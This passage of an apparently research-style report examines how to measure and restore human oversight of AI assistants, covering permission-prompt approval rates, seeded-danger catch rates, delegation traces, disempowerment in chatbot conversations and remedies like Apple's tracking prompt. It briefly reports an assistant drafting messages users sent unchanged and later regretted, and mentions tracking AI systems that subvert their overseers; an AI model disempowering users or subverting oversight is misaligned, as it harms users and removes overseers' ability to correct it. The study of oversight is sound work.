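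Kulveit and colleagues can accept all of this and still worry about who decides the goals. A patient benefits from the software as long as the clinic, the manufacturer and the health service have reasons to care whether she stays well. However carefully she chooses her own settings, she can't use them to ensure that those reasons exist.

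## How to measure whether control is eroding

Researchers can measure whether individual users are losing control over their assistants, though it is hard to test whether whole societies are losing influence. The easiest figure to get is the approval rate for permission prompts, but it is almost useless for judging whether users are paying attention.

### Why the approval rate is uninformative

When dangerous prompts are rare, the approval rate barely distinguishes careful review from automatic approval. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous prompt and approves the rest has an approval rate of 99.9%, while someone who approves everything unread scores 100%.

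More generally, let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *H* the share of dangerous prompts the user refuses and *F* the share of safe prompts she refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − *pH* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the approval rate hardly depends on how many of the dangerous prompts users refuse. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code would then be equally consistent with users who refuse every dangerous prompt and 2.9% of safe ones, and with users who refuse no dangerous prompts and 3.0% of safe ones.

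Tracking the approval rate over time doesn't show whether control is eroding, because the rate rises if the agent improves, if users stop reading, or if the most cautious users leave.

### Catch rates, sensitivity and bias

A seeded test measures *H*, the catch rate, directly:

catch rate = seeded dangers refused ÷ seeded dangers shown.

The tester needs convincing imitations of dangerous actions and a way to show them without running them. Airport software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The method measures groups more precisely than individuals. Anthropic's 1,053 testers had a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. But a user who misses all five imitations she is shown could still have a true catch rate as high as 45%, since someone with that rate would miss five in a row about 5% of the time.

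Frequently seeding dangerous prompts also tends to raise the catch rate, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The catch rate can also overstate how well people recognize danger, since someone who refuses half of all prompts at random will catch about half of the dangerous ones.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, deals with this by using both kinds of refusal. It assumes that every prompt gives the reviewer some impression of danger, which is stronger on average when the danger is real. She refuses when the impression passes her threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions that dangerous and safe prompts make. Bias, written *c*, describes where she sets the threshold, and a positive value means that she leans towards approving. The formulas are

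*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(16%) is about −1.

The testers' catch rate was lower late in a session than early on. Suppose they also refused 3% of safe commands early on, a figure borrowed from ordinary users. The meaning of the drop then depends on what share of safe commands they refused later.

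| Stage of the session | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused (assumed) | Sensitivity *d′* | Bias *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, refusing as many safe commands as before | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, refusing far fewer safe commands | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Late, skipping seven prompts in ten | 5% | 0.9% | 0.72 | 2.01 |

If testers still refused 3% of safe commands, they had almost lost the ability to tell safe commands from dangerous ones. If they refused only 0.5%, they could tell the difference as well as before but needed a stronger suspicion to refuse. In the last row, testers approve seven prompts in ten unread and read the others as carefully as at the start, so they refuse about 30% as many commands of each kind as they did at first. This appears in the formulas mainly as a change in bias, although the cause is inattention.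 Recording how long each prompt stays on the screen would help detect inattention, since nobody can review a long command in half a second.

A lean towards approving isn't necessarily a fault. Refusing makes sense when

chance of danger × cost of missing it > chance of safety × cost of a needless refusal.

Suppose a needless refusal costs the bookkeeper $1 of her time. If a missed danger would cost $500, she should refuse whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 501. If it would cost $50,000, she should refuse whenever the chance is above 1 in 50,001. A bias toward approving is therefore better evidence of erosion if she is no more cautious about deleting a client's folder than about moving a calendar entry.

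### What users would choose and what they undo

An active choice shows whether people have the settings they want:

mismatch rate = users whose pick differs from their current setting ÷ users asked.

The direction of the mismatches matters as much as their number. If 150 of 1,000 users pick tighter limits than they have now and 50 pick looser ones, the mismatch rate is 20%, but only the 150 are evidence of lost control. Careless answers inflate the mismatch rate. If a tenth of users pick at random between two options, about 5% of all users will appear mismatched even if everyone is content. Asking some users again a week later gives an estimate of this noise.

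A mismatch rate can't measure what people would want after trying the alternative. Some search-engine users, for example, came to like Bing after using it. The rate could also fall while control was still eroding if people value tighter limits less once they have lost them, as the gift-card experiment suggested.

Reversal is easier to observe, because it requires only a record of settings:

reversal rate = users who undo a step during a period ÷ users who still had it at the start of the period.

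The time to reversal is how long it takes for a given share of users, such as a quarter, to undo the step. People who leave the product complicate both this measure and the share of users who undo the step. Suppose 100 users let an assistant send email without asking. In the first month, 10 undo this and 40 cancel their subscriptions. In the second month, 10 of the remaining 50 undo it. A simple count gives 20 reversals out of 100. But 90% did not undo it in the first month, and 80% of those remaining did not undo it in the second. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives 0.72, for an estimate that 28% would have undone it within two months if nobody had cancelled.

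This calculation assumes that people who cancelled would have behaved like those who stayed. That assumption fails for someone who cancelled because the assistant wrote to the wrong client, so researchers should report cancellations separately.

Comparing the reversal rate after a visible mistake with the rate in an ordinary week is more useful than either figure alone. If 4% of affected users tighten their settings in the week after a mistake and 1% do so in other weeks, mistakes evidently matter to them. If both rates are 1%, either the mistakes were trivial or users aren't adjusting their settings in response. The comparison misses mistakes that nobody noticed and users who respond by checking the assistant more closely without changing their settings.

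### Performance without the AI

The ability to take over requires a test with the AI switched off, and a comparison group that never used it:

change in unassisted skill = (users' later score − users' earlier score) − (comparison group's later score − its earlier score).

Suppose bookkeepers who have used an assistant for a year drop from 80 to 70 points on a test of writing to late payers, while bookkeepers without one drop from 80 to 77. The assistant accounts for about 7 of the 10 points, provided the groups were otherwise alike. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison group, so a busier schedule remained a possible explanation for the fall in detection. Testing people again after a few weeks of unassisted work would also help distinguish a lost skill from a habit of relying on the AI. The test needs to cover only the skills a person would use to check the system's work or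 replace it.

### How much of the work a person steers

A company can also count how often people take part:

steering share = pieces of work that a person directed or contributed to ÷ all pieces of work.

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but people remain involved.

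A high share of AI-written code is weak evidence that programmers have lost control of it, because a programmer can tell an agent what to build and reject two attempts without typing any code herself. Across Google, the share of code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. If this 75% and the 88% of changes steered by a person described the same set of changes, at least 63% of them would be both written by AI and steered by a person.

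OpenAI measures how often its agents complete tasks without human intervention. In October 2026, they did so for 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The remaining tasks include failures, so they can't all be counted as tasks that people steered. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, avoids this problem by counting only successes. It found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

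Counting interventions can also hide how thinly people spread their attention. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Even if its researchers had only supervised, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. The steering share could stay at 88% while that time halved, as long as someone still typed one instruction per task. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers divide their time, as well as incidents in which AI systems subvert the people in charge of them.

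The steering share could fall because agents are improving or because people are giving up. To tell which, researchers need to know how many errors get through.

### Study designs that separate the explanations

The average share of tasks that users delegate can rise even if no user delegates more. Suppose 50 cautious users delegate 20% of their tasks and 50 keen users delegate 60%, for an average of 40%. If 40 of the cautious users leave and nobody else changes, the average rises to 53%. A panel, which follows the same people over time, prevents this mistake as long as the researchers also report who dropped out. The Facebook record was a panel, but Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced Claude Code users was not.

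A panel can't separate the effect of a new default from other events that month, such as the release of a better model. A staggered rollout solves this if the provider changes the default for randomly chosen groups on different dates, because the people still waiting show what would have happened without the change. Claude Code's auto mode reached subscribers on different plans at different times, but Anthropic didn't choose the order at random. Enterprise customers, who got it later, have administrators and company rules that individual subscribers lack. Comparing the two groups would be informative only if their settings had been changing in parallel before the rollout.

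Staggered rollouts end once everyone has the new default, which is too soon to detect a slow loss of control. A provider could instead keep a random group of users on the old default for a year or more. If those users catch up with everyone else anyway, as many pension savers did, the default only made the change happen sooner. If they keep the old limits and still prefer them, while everyone else has come to accept the new ones, the default has probably changed what people want.

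A held-back group needn't be large. A study needs about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between mismatch rates of 15% and 20%. One ethical objection is that holding users back could leave them less safe, since Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than its testers did. A provider could reduce this risk by giving the held-back group the check as well as the prompts.

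Separating erosion from warranted delegation requires one more series of figures, the system's own error rate. What reaches the world is

missed errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate).

| | Error rate | Catch rate | Missed errors per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 80% | 4 |
| A year later, if the system improves a lot | 0.5% | 40% | 3 |
| A year later, if it improves a little | 1% | 40% | 6 |

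In both later cases the user checks half as well as before. If the error rate has fallen to 0.5%, she is still better off, and checking less looks justified. If it has fallen only to 1%, her checking has declined by more than the system has improved. Asking users at the same intervals how much they trust the system would show whether they know which case they are in. The measure should also weight errors by the harm they do, since three misdirected tax returns are worse than six clumsy greetings.

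### Delegation traces

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, measured both trust and delegation. They recruited 56 people from the Politecnico di Milano, mostly computing students, who each watched seven short videos and answered a question about the order of events. Participants then saw an answer presented as an AI's, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4 and chose what they would do with a similar task in future.

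Across the 392 trials, participants chose to use the AI but verify its output in 59%, to reject its help in 29% and to delegate fully in 12%. When a participant's trust was one point above her own average, her odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. But even in trials with a high trust rating (3 or 4), participants kept some control 79% of the time.

Willingness to delegate also rose during the session. After adjusting for trust, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation increased by 22% with each further task (95% confidence interval 2% to 45%), or by a factor of about 3.3 from the first task to the seventh. Trust showed no such trend. Gradual erosion of control would look like this on a small scale, but Chiatti and colleagues note that learning, familiarity or fatigue could each produce the same pattern. Participants also never actually handed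 over a task, so their choices had no consequences.

Participants assigned to see some deliberately wrong answers had about one-sixth the odds of choosing stronger delegation, which is some evidence that people delegate according to how reliable the system is. However, only 13 people were in those groups, and the interval for the odds ratio is wide (0.05 to 0.63). Designers also have reason for caution, because people who could inspect and edit a diagram of how the system had interpreted the video were more willing to delegate, but their delegation matched their trust no better.

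Because intentions are a poor substitute for behaviour, Chiatti and colleagues propose recording delegation as it happens, in what they call a delegation trace. For each task *t*, the trace is

*D*ₜ = ⟨*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ⟩

where *s* is the scope of what the user hands over, *o* is the checking she does afterwards and *r* is whether she takes back control when something goes wrong. For example, the bookkeeper might let her assistant draft 12 replies (scope), open three and check the amount in one against an invoice (oversight), then rewrite that one and answer the client herself from then on (recovery). Researchers would read the three parts together, because handing over a lot and stepping in promptly may be better oversight than handing over a little and never looking. They would also record time pressure, how competent the user thinks the AI is and what she has at stake.

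Nobody has yet built or validated this system. A log would show that the bookkeeper opened a draft but not that she read it, so finding out whether she catches errors would still require planting some in the drafts.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for loss of control in chatbot conversations. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each of these. For actions, they rate the potential as severe when a user hands the chatbot many decisions across different parts of life.

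Researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest on a scale from none to severe.

| What the classifier looked for | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
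| Signs that a user had acquired distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken actions that didn't fit her values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | Below 1% |

In some conversations the assistant wrote out romantic messages in full, sometimes with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The bookkeeper is in a similar position when a reply goes out under her name in words she wouldn't have chosen.

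Sharma and colleagues say their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never return to say so. Classifier errors could instead make the figures too high. More than 95% of the classifier's grades were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can still mistake a moderate case for a severe one. When the true rate is below one in 1,000, wrongly grading one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as severe would more than double the measured rate.

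Among conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't attribute it to them. Different people may have started to give feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The data don't follow the same users over time, so they can't show whether individuals changed.

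In conversations already graded moderate or severe, most of the patterns of distorted belief that the researchers identified grew more extreme as the conversation continued. This resembles a series of small steps, but escalation will look common in any such selection, because a conversation that ends somewhere extreme has usually started somewhere milder. A fair test would take conversations that began similarly and count how many escalated.

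Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Satisfaction scores therefore share the weakness of approval rates. A provider that relied on them could mistake growing dependence for a better product.

### What each account predicts for these measures

The measures are most informative in combination, because each of the rival accounts can explain almost any one of them.

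| Measure | Erosion through small steps | Warranted delegation | Changed form of oversight | Discrete decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to seeded errors | Falls over months, for costly errors too | Holds for costly errors | May fall for the user alone, but not for the user and other checks together | Shifts on the date of the change |
| Missed errors, weighted by cost | Rise, or fall by less than the system's improvement would allow | Fall as the system improves | Hold or fall | Jump up or down once |
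| Mismatch rate in a panel | Grows while the default stays the same | Stays low | Low once users understand the new arrangement | Appears at once, then shrinks as people switch back |
| Reversals after a visible mistake | Hardly more than in other weeks | Several times more than in other weeks | Few, because users step in without changing settings | Few where an administrator has locked the setting |
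| Performance without the AI | Falls on work the user may have to take back | Falls only on work she can safely leave to the system | Skill at checking holds, even if skill at the task fades | Unchanged at first |
| Users held back from a new default | Loosen anyway, whether or not errors fall | Loosen as errors fall | Loosen once they have other checks | Keep their old settings |

Providers have published very little data on whether control is eroding. Anthropic has released approval rates, the share of users with broad allow-rules, and the results of one seeded test on hired testers. The steering figures from OpenAI and Google describe their own staff. No provider appears to publish catch rates for ordinary customers over time, refusals of safe prompts alongside them, mismatch or reversal rates for AI permissions, or results from users held back from a new default. Mitchell and colleagues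 attribute the gap to developers judging agents mostly by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treating oversight as a separate matter. Reversal rates would probably be the easiest to add, because a provider can calculate them from the setting changes its product already records.

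## Which interventions have restored control

Providers publish so little about AI permissions that most of the evidence on restoring control comes from phones, browsers and older kinds of automation. Much of it describes what a company offered, which may differ from what users got back. A case counts as *reversed* only if it has a measured fall in control, an intervention and a measured recovery. Records seldom cover the period before a loss began, so a measured shortfall can replace the measured fall. For example, a survey might show that many people have a setting that they reject when asked. A remedy *slowed* a loss if it removed or prevented some of it without a measured recovery. It had *no effect* if the measure hardly changed, and it is *untested* if one of the measurements is missing.

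### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple gives each iPhone an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Until April 2021, apps could read the code unless the phone's owner had found and turned on a setting called "Limit Ad Tracking". Since then, each app has had to ask for permission in a prompt that Apple largely words. An app can't read the code without permission, and it may not show the prompt again to someone who has refused.

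*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) measured the change using records of about 30 billion ad impressions a day from a platform that buys advertising space on phones. The table covers Apple users in the United States at each point where tracking could stop.

| | 1 April 2021, settings page only | 31 March 2022, with the prompt |
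|---|---|---|
| Adults (apps may not track children) | 93% | 93% |
| Adults who had not refused tracking for the whole phone | 79% | 54% |
| Of those, users whose app asked | No question needed | 93% |
| Of those, users who said yes | No question needed | 36% |
| Trackable share of all traffic | 74% | 17% |

These are shares of advertising traffic, so people who see more ads count for more. Android phones had no such prompt, and their trackable share stayed at about 94%, so a general change in attitudes is unlikely to explain the fall. The fall averaged about 46 percentage points across all 19 countries in the data and was smallest in Indonesia, at about 24 points.

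This is a reversal by the standard above. Only 21% of adults had refused tracking when they had to find the setting themselves. A year after the prompt arrived, 46% had refused it for the whole phone, and most of the others refused when an app asked. If only phone-wide refusals had risen, the trackable share would have fallen to about 50%. The app-by-app question accounts for roughly the other 33 points of the drop.

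Some of those refusals came from Apple's wording. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 adults in the US and UK either the prompt that Apple requires of other companies or the one it uses for its own personalised advertising. Agreement was 12.4 percentage points lower with the required prompt. If Apple's gentler wording had raised agreement in the table from 36% to about 48%, the trackable share would have been roughly 22% instead of 17%. Wording therefore explains only a small part of the fall, unless it also led people to refuse tracking for the whole phone.

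### What the prompt left alone

The prompt controls access to the advertising identifier, but companies have other ways to recognise a phone. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after Apple's new rules. The rules blocked the identifier, but the average number of tracking libraries (ready-made code that collects data for other companies) stayed about the same. Many apps still collected enough technical detail to identify a phone by its combination of features, a method called fingerprinting. Some apps used fingerprinting to establish a shared identifier, in breach of Apple's policies. Apple also exempted some practices, including tracking by a company within its own apps and tracking for credit scoring.

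Kraft and colleagues describe Apple as preventing companies from collecting data without consent. That is true of the advertising identifier, but it overstates the protection against tracking as a whole. A user who refused limited one tracking method, but may have believed she had stopped them all.

Agreement has also risen since the launch. Adjust, which measures advertising for app makers, reported rates of 16% in May 2021 and 25% in 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) gives 34% for spring 2023 and 35% for spring 2025, and the rate reached 38% in early 2026. A competitor, AppsFlyer (2025), reports 50% worldwide. The two companies have different customers and may count differently, and both serve advertisers who want the rate to rise.

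These figures could mean that the remedy is eroding, as apps learn when to ask and users tire of refusing. But the rate can also rise without anyone changing their mind, if people who would refuse stop seeing the prompt. Suppose 36 of 100 people would say yes to any app. If all 100 see the prompt, the rate is 36%. If 20 of those who would refuse turn off such requests for the whole phone, only 80 people see the prompt and the rate is 45%. Published rates count only people who saw the prompt, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

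Germany may soon provide a better test. In August 2026 its competition authority made binding a commitment by Apple to redesign the prompt there within four months, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). The authority had objected that Apple steered people towards refusing other companies' requests and accepting Apple's own. Apple will remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", and app makers will get up to 4,000 characters, instead of one or two sentences, to argue for personalised advertising. In a statement carried by Euronext, Apple maintains that the existing prompt is "clear, easy-to-understand and effective". If agreement in Germany rises well above that in neighbouring countries, the old design was responsible for some refusals, though the longer argument could also be responsible for some of the new acceptances.

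### Permissions that expire

Apple's prompt needs an answer from the user, but Android can remove permissions without one. If someone hasn't opened an app for a few months, the phone withdraws the app's access to sensitive data such as location, and the app has to ask again. Google introduced this in Android 11 in 2020 and announced its extension to billions of older devices the next year (Google, 2021). *What's new in Android Privacy* (N-Marandi, 2021) reports that Android reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in one 14-day period.

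Unlike an off switch, expiry works for people who never think about their settings. In the earlier model of acceptance and reversal, letting permissions expire for another 4% of delegating users each month would cut the long-run share who delegate from 83% to 50%, even if nobody paid more attention to their settings.

The Android figures show that the reset removed permissions, but not how many users granted them again or would have wanted to. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) adds that the length of the waiting period is unclear and that some reset permissions reappeared when people reviewed them in the settings. On this evidence, the reset slowed the build-up of permissions.

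Google's Chrome browser offers better evidence that letting permissions expire can match what people want. Websites may send notifications to anyone who has once agreed to them, but Agarwal's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* reports that users interact with fewer than 1% of them. Chrome now withdraws the permission from sites that send many notifications to people who rarely respond. It tells the user, who can restore the permission or turn the feature off. In Google's tests, the number of notifications fell significantly while total clicks on them hardly changed, so people had evidently lost few notifications that they used.

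That counts as a reversal, although Google published no exact figures. Clicks are also an imperfect sign of what people value, since someone may be glad of a weather warning that she reads but doesn't click. *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026) reports a reduction of more than 7 billion notifications a day on Android. That total also reflects blocking scam networks and limiting how fast sites can send, so it overstates what expiry achieved.

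Neither system would have helped the bookkeeper much, because both act on permissions that people have stopped using, and she uses her assistant every day. An expiry rule for AI agents would need to treat each permission separately, so that an assistant that hadn't shared a file for three months would have to ask before sharing another. Even that rule would leave her most-used permissions in place, including the one to send replies.

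### Choice screens for browsers and search engines

European regulators have tried to weaken the effect of defaults by requiring phones to show choice screens, which list browsers or search engines for the user to pick from. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) estimates that such measures cut Google's search share by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area. *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) reviews choice screens for both browsers and search engines and finds that market shares typically shift by less than 2%.

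The grade is "no effect", but a choice screen that leaves most people with the same search engine may have worked properly as a way to give users control. Whether it did depends on how many people had a search engine they didn't want. In the American search experiment, almost every Google user who had to choose picked Google, so there was little mismatch to correct. A regulator who wants more competition would still call this result a failure.

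In Russia and Turkey, changes to default settings cut Google's market share by more than ten percentage points. Decarolis and colleagues attribute the difference in the measures' effects partly to the number of users each one covered and to local market conditions. A larger shift doesn't necessarily mean that users regained more control, because market shares alone don't show whether people moved to a search engine they had wanted all along or inattentively stayed with whatever the new arrangement gave them.

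Browser choice screens have had a clearer effect, at least for one small competitor. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reports in *Six Million Selections Later* that people have selected Firefox on these screens more than six million times since the EU's Digital Markets Act began to require them. It also cites independent researchers who compared the EU with 43 other countries and estimated that the law raised Firefox's daily users by 113% on iPhones and iPads and by 12% on Android.

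Firefox's users can double with only a small shift in the market. If 1% of iPhone users had Firefox before, a 113% rise takes it to about 2.1%. The choice screen would then have restored control to about one iPhone user in a hundred, who would have chosen Firefox but had been held back by the previous default.

The difference between the two kinds of phone probably comes from when the screen appears. ITdaily's *Firefox gains millions of users thanks to European DMA regulations* explains that Apple shows it when someone first opens Safari, its own browser, while Android users mostly see it when they set up or reset a phone. Many Android users may therefore never have seen it, and those who did mostly saw it among many other setup questions.

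### Off switches and withdrawn functions

Mozilla also added an off switch for AI to Firefox after users complained. HotHardware's *Firefox Becomes First Major Browser With A Full AI Kill Switch* describes a page in the desktop settings where people can block individual AI functions, such as translation, link previews and the sidebar chatbot, or block all of them, including any that Mozilla adds later.

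That last option matters when control is lost in steps, because a single decision also covers functions that don't exist yet. Most settings cover one function, so a user who wants no AI has to notice and refuse each new one.

By June 2026, 1% of Firefox users had used the browser's switch to turn off all AI features and another 3% had turned off some, according to The Next Web's *Firefox's AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. These low rates don't establish the article's conclusion that people wanted the option but didn't want to use it. The same 4% could mean that about 5% of users wanted less AI and most of them found the settings page, or that 40% did and only a tenth of them found it. Most Firefox users chose to install a browser that didn't come with their computer, so they may be better than average at finding settings, which favours the lower estimate. But nobody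 has reported asking them whether they wanted less AI, and the switch remains untested as a way to restore control.

Providers sometimes reverse a default themselves. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the screen so that users can search for things they have seen. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on a new range of computers. Security researchers objected that an intruder could easily read the stored record, and in June Microsoft made the feature opt-in. It postponed the launch and made Recall generally available in April 2025, still as an opt-in feature.

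The change came before most people could have had Recall, so there was no loss of control to measure and no recovery. It may still have protected more people than any later remedy could have, because nobody had to find a setting. The useful measure of control would be how many owners of these computers then chose to turn Recall on.

Apple suspended AI summaries of news notifications in January 2025 after some of them attributed false headlines to news organisations, including the BBC. The suspension stopped these errors, but it also took the summaries away from people who liked them and gave users no more control over their phones.

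Both companies acted after public criticism of a visible fault. A permission that gradually grows broader than users want may never produce a false headline or an alarming security report, so providers will feel less pressure to withdraw it.

### Why the prompt worked where a settings page did not

The share of people who restrict something varies enormously with how they meet the choice and what they are choosing.

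| What people met | How often they chose the tighter limit or the alternative |
|---|---|
| Apple's old tracking setting, in a menu | 21% of adults, weighted by traffic |
| Firefox's AI controls, in a menu | 4% of users |
| Apple's tracking prompt, in an app | 64% of those who saw it, weighted by traffic |
| Android's option to share location only while using an app | About 80% of the time |
| A direct question about search engines | 1.2% of Google users chose Bing |
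| Claude Code's permission prompts | 3% of prompts refused |

A settings page helps only people who remember, find and understand it. Apple's prompt reached everyone who opened an app whose developer wanted to track them, and it named the app. Users didn't need to form a general opinion about privacy, and refusing took no more effort than agreeing. The design also protected people who never saw the prompt, because an app had no access until the user agreed.

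The prompt even led people to the settings page, where refusals for the whole phone more than doubled after it appeared. Kraft and colleagues suggest that people who care about privacy may have wanted to refuse in advance, or that repeated prompts annoyed people until they refused them all at once. Annoyance usually makes people agree to things, but here it could have led them to refuse, because Apple let them stop the prompts with a single refusal.

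But the last two rows of the table show that asking users doesn't always change much. Most of the search users already had what they wanted. Programmers who use Claude Code have a different problem, because refusing a command stops their own work until they explain what they want instead or do it themselves. By contrast, someone who refuses tracking can still play her game, and an advertiser bears most of the loss.

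The two cases also differ in frequency, since an iPhone app asks once while an agent may ask 50 times in a session. Prompts therefore work well for decisions that come up rarely and that users lose little by refusing, such as whether an assistant may ever share files outside the business, but poorly for every command the assistant runs.

Assistants could also offer narrower permissions, as Android does with location. Android users once had to choose between giving an app their location all the time and not giving it at all. N-Marandi reports that when they could share it only while using the app, they usually did. An assistant could offer to send replies without asking, but only to clients who had written first, or only for today. The bookkeeper might accept a permission like that if the only choices weren't full permission and a question about every message.

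### Planted dangers as a remedy for inattention

Airport software measures a screener's catch rate by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. The fake weapons may also raise that rate, because they make threats more common and the software tells the screener immediately whether she caught them.

Laboratory experiments support both parts of that idea. In a simulated baggage search that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Newly trained airport screeners showed the same weakness in a later experiment. In 2007 Wolfe's group tried several remedies that failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep catching targets after these became rare again and the feedback stopped.

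This meets the standard for a reversal, but only in a laboratory and over the length of an experiment. Rare targets had biased people against raising an alarm without changing their sensitivity. Practice moved the bias back, but it couldn't have helped people who had never learned what a weapon looks like.

Moving the bias back also makes people refuse more safe commands. If only bias changed among Anthropic's testers during a session, restoring their catch rate from 5% to 17% would raise refusals of safe commands from 0.5% to 3%, based on the figures assumed earlier. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would needlessly refuse two or three more commands a day, but would catch an additional one in eight dangerous commands, approximately.

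Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for AI agents. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's work and, when a reviewer misses one, give that person a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge staff. Reviewers may also learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones. So far, the method is a way to measure reviewers' attention to AI agents' work, and its value as a remedy there is untested.

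### Deciding before the AI does

Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people who see a suggestion first tend to give answers closer to it. It also records what they would have answered alone.

In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs that slow people down. One asked people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for the suggestion, and one showed it only on request. Together, the designs significantly reduced how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, compared with simply showing them its suggestion and an explanation. They didn't eliminate the problem, and they helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the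 most.

People who agree with an AI's mistakes less often may be judging its advice better, or they may just be agreeing with it less overall. Fogliato and colleagues found signs of less agreement overall in 2022, when they asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. People defend an answer once they have given it, so recording one first may lead them to ignore good advice, which doesn't give them much more control.

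These designs slowed the loss of independent judgement in experiments, since groups that used them deferred less than the others. Neither study showed that the designs restore attention in people who have already become inattentive. To decide first, the bookkeeper would have to note what she wants to tell a client before opening the assistant's draft, which would make the draft less useful.

### Fewer and larger decisions

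Users might also review an agent's work more carefully if it asked for approval less often. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they think harder about a decision that covers a whole task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together, so that the user can judge whether they make sense as a group, which is hard to do one command at a time.

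This works for code, drafts and anything else that waits for approval, but not for email that has already gone out. A reviewer can also miss a single bad change in a batch with 40 good ones, and the agent may end up doing something its plan didn't describe. Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter approval for actions that can't be undone. They also argue that organisations need to know how many agents one person can supervise well, borrowing the idea of a manager's "span of control".

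No one has yet measured how these interventions affect catch rates. A provider could run a simple test by giving the same seeded errors to users who review single actions and to users who review batches, then counting how many errors each group finds per minute.

### Practice without the system

Regulators have long worried about how automation affects airline pilots' skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow.

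In 2014 Casner and colleagues studied which skills fade when pilots rely on automation. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

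If that pattern holds for office work, the bookkeeper may still write well after two years with an assistant but no longer remember which clients are late and what she has promised them. She would do better to run the whole process herself for one week every few months, from the list of unpaid invoices to the final phone call, than to write an occasional letter herself, which would practise the wrong skill.

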